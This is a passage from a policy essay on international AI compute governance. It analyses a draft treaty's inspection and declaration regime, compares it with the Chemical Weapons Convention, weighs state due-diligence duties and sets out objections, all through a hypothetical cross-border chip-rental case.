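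Operators could keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, but a company with a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. The operator would declare what its chips were doing and accept continuous checks, which could include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeating some of the declared work. If the technical body decided these checks weren't good enough, the chips would have to be switched off. That could interrupt service for every deployer in the building, including those that had declared their work honestly.

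Deployers could keep running existing models, and the draft sets no limit on compute for inference. The French deployer could run inference on its 1,000 chips all year. But to fine-tune an older model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, it would need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the Malaysian site. The inspectors would check that it used only approved training methods, and the technical body would have supervised access to its code and data.

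Scher and colleagues exempt inference partly because, in August 2025, they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They acknowledge that more capable models would require controls on inference too, and that these would be more invasive. AI systems have since become much better at AI research, so the exemption is now harder to defend.

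The draft doesn't choose among the four counting rules. It requires each state to stop training runs above the limit by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which could make Malaysia, the United States and France all responsible for the same run. This overlap is harmless under a ban on individual runs, because all three states can forbid the same run. For runs that need approval, the technical body might receive three reports and would have to recognise them as one run. Counting the same run more than once would matter much more under a national quota.

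Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the coalition, but companies from those countries could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If France stayed out, its deployer could keep renting in Malaysia. Scher and colleagues say members could ban such rentals, and even API access to models, if necessary.

### Who proves compliance to whom?

Baker and colleagues use the terms "Prover" for the party that has to show it is keeping the rules and "Verifier" for the party that checks. The Prover may be a company or, under an international agreement, a government that regulates the companies on its territory. The Verifier may be another government or an independent body.

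If Malaysia is the Prover in the French case, it has to prove things that only the US provider and the French deployer know. Baker and colleagues would therefore require declarations from organisations that own large amounts of compute and from those that use it. Malaysia could make these declarations a legal condition of operating there, and the provider could require them in its customers' contracts.

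The Verifier would then check that the declared work happened and followed the rules, and use compute accounting to look for undeclared work on the same chips. It would also have to look for hidden data centres. The Malaysian government would answer for those more than the provider would, because the companies can't prove that nobody else in the country has a secret cluster.

If the Verifier finds a violation, it still has to decide whether to blame the customer, the provider or a government. Baker and colleagues suggest using duties to report to decide this, since a provider or host government should normally notice a violation before an international inspector does. Its report would be evidence against the customer, while its silence may suggest that it was complicit. This is a useful starting point, but silence is weak evidence when a provider can't see its customers' work or when a customer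 has divided a job among several providers.

These checks are meant for very large jobs, so they might miss the French deployer's 1,000 chips running for one month, and they aren't designed for a cluster of 17. A coalition that adopted the 16-chip limit would need to inspect more closely. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, so inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately. They also note that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that have to agree.

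### The chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention already makes states answer for private industry. Many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary commercial uses, as AI chips do. The convention has 193 member countries, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes a similar system of mandatory declarations for data centres.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as reproduced on the US convention website, requires each state to ban prohibited activities by people and companies on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction. Each state must also set up a National Authority to deal with the international inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to an OPCW checklist for legislators, national law must make companies report what the authority needs for its declarations. In India, the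 authority's planned duties included checking these declarations and protecting confidential information, according to a statement on Indian Kanoon.

For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in large quantities, a plant has to declare production above 30 tonnes a year. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes are open to international inspection, and the inspectorate picks sites at random, according to the treaty text hosted by FAS. Inspectors mainly check that the declaration is accurate and that the plant's activities are consistent with the treaty, according to UK government guidance (2016).

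Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, plants don't have to declare exact amounts. The version on acts.co.za lists broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes and 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. A data centre could report its customers' compute in similar ranges, which would reveal less about their business. The edges of the ranges should match the compute agreement's thresholds, because a report of "between 5 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^24" wouldn't show whether a customer had passed 10^24.

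The comparison with chemical plants is less helpful when a data centre serves foreign customers. A chemical plant makes its product in one place, so counting by location is natural and inspectors can examine the equipment that made it. A data centre in Malaysia can train a model for a French company, and the model can be sent abroad over the internet within hours. The site and its records will show how busy the chips were, but perhaps not what they were used to produce.

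The convention extends beyond borders in one respect, by requiring states to apply their criminal law to their own citizens abroad. Article VII limits this duty to "natural persons", meaning human beings. A compute treaty with the same wording would require the United States to apply its criminal law to an American engineer in Malaysia, but not necessarily to an American cloud company's business there. Since US companies operate so much of the world's compute, a compute treaty should probably cover companies explicitly.

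States also choose the penalties. An early OPCW paper on national laws allows either criminal or administrative sanctions. If a compute treaty left states the same freedom, one country could impose a large fine on the provider while another sent the customer's manager to prison.

### What states owe without a treaty

States have some duties to prevent harm even if they never sign an AI agreement. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states. Under the standard that developed from such cases, which lawyers call due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm, but it isn't automatically responsible when a private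 company causes it.

*From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on AI-assisted cyber and influence operations, applies this standard to cloud providers. States would meet their duty by regulating providers, for example by requiring them to identify customers, keep records, report certain risky activities and suspend access in defined cases. How much a state should require would depend on factors such as the likely harm, what the state knows and how much control the provider has. The paper doesn't argue that providers themselves owe a general duty under international law.

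These factors would divide responsibility in the French case among three states. Malaysia controls the site, the United States has the most influence over the provider, and France can investigate the deployer. Each could reasonably be expected to act, but none would have to count the deployer's FLOP.

Due diligence is also a poor basis for enforcing a numerical limit. Training a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't in itself violate another state's rights, and general international law sets no compute threshold above which training is unlawful. *From Compute to Coercion* points out that states can often use international law only when an operation is serious enough to count as prohibited intervention or force and can be attributed to a state. Many smaller operations may together do considerable harm without reaching that point.

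A treaty can supply the missing number, but it should also specify how hard states have to try. Suppose the US provider deceives Malaysia's inspectors and hides a banned training run. Under a due-diligence standard, Malaysia could defend itself by showing that its checks were reasonable. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires states not to permit such runs and to prevent dangerous development. This stricter wording gives governments more reason to inspect, but it could put Malaysia in breach for being deceived, even if its checks were reasonable.

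### Objections to the draft

Malaysia might reasonably object that the draft gives too much power to the United States and China. They would be the first members of the Executive Council, which could amend the agreement without other members' consent. Their inspectors could also refuse a training run on Malaysian soil. Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects who leads in AI, and that a small council can respond quickly. They would allow the council to grow, and point out that international inspectors already monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities.

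Those precedents show that states sometimes accept inspections, but not that they would accept them here. *How to Catch a GPU* excludes sovereignty, along with legal and commercial obstacles, from its assessment of treaty mechanisms, so its findings that a method is technically feasible don't resolve Malaysia's objection.

A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to disable its large chip clusters or move them to places the council approved. In the example, if Malaysia withdrew, the Japanese owner's chips would be disabled or moved, and the withdrawal article does not provide for compensation.

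The French deployer would probably worry most about its trade secrets. Under the draft, supervised staff could examine training code and data, the facility would log their access, and inspectors couldn't take storage devices away. But the technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it learned that was relevant to compliance, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. The secure facilities that Baker and colleagues propose for re-running work are a better answer in principle, but the technology needs more development before rival governments could rely on it.

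The largest obstacle is political will. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Only governments that accept something like that estimate will be persuaded. A government that thinks the risk is far smaller would see a treaty that requires it to give up valuable technology and let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

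They therefore suggest building up to the agreement in stages. In an early stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential information each year about their most important AI systems, including the location and capacity of the data centres, and would notify each other before major training runs. Governments could use this period to test the counting rules on real cross-border rentals. Counting the same chips twice would be a nuisance at that stage, but it wouldn't push any country over a cap.
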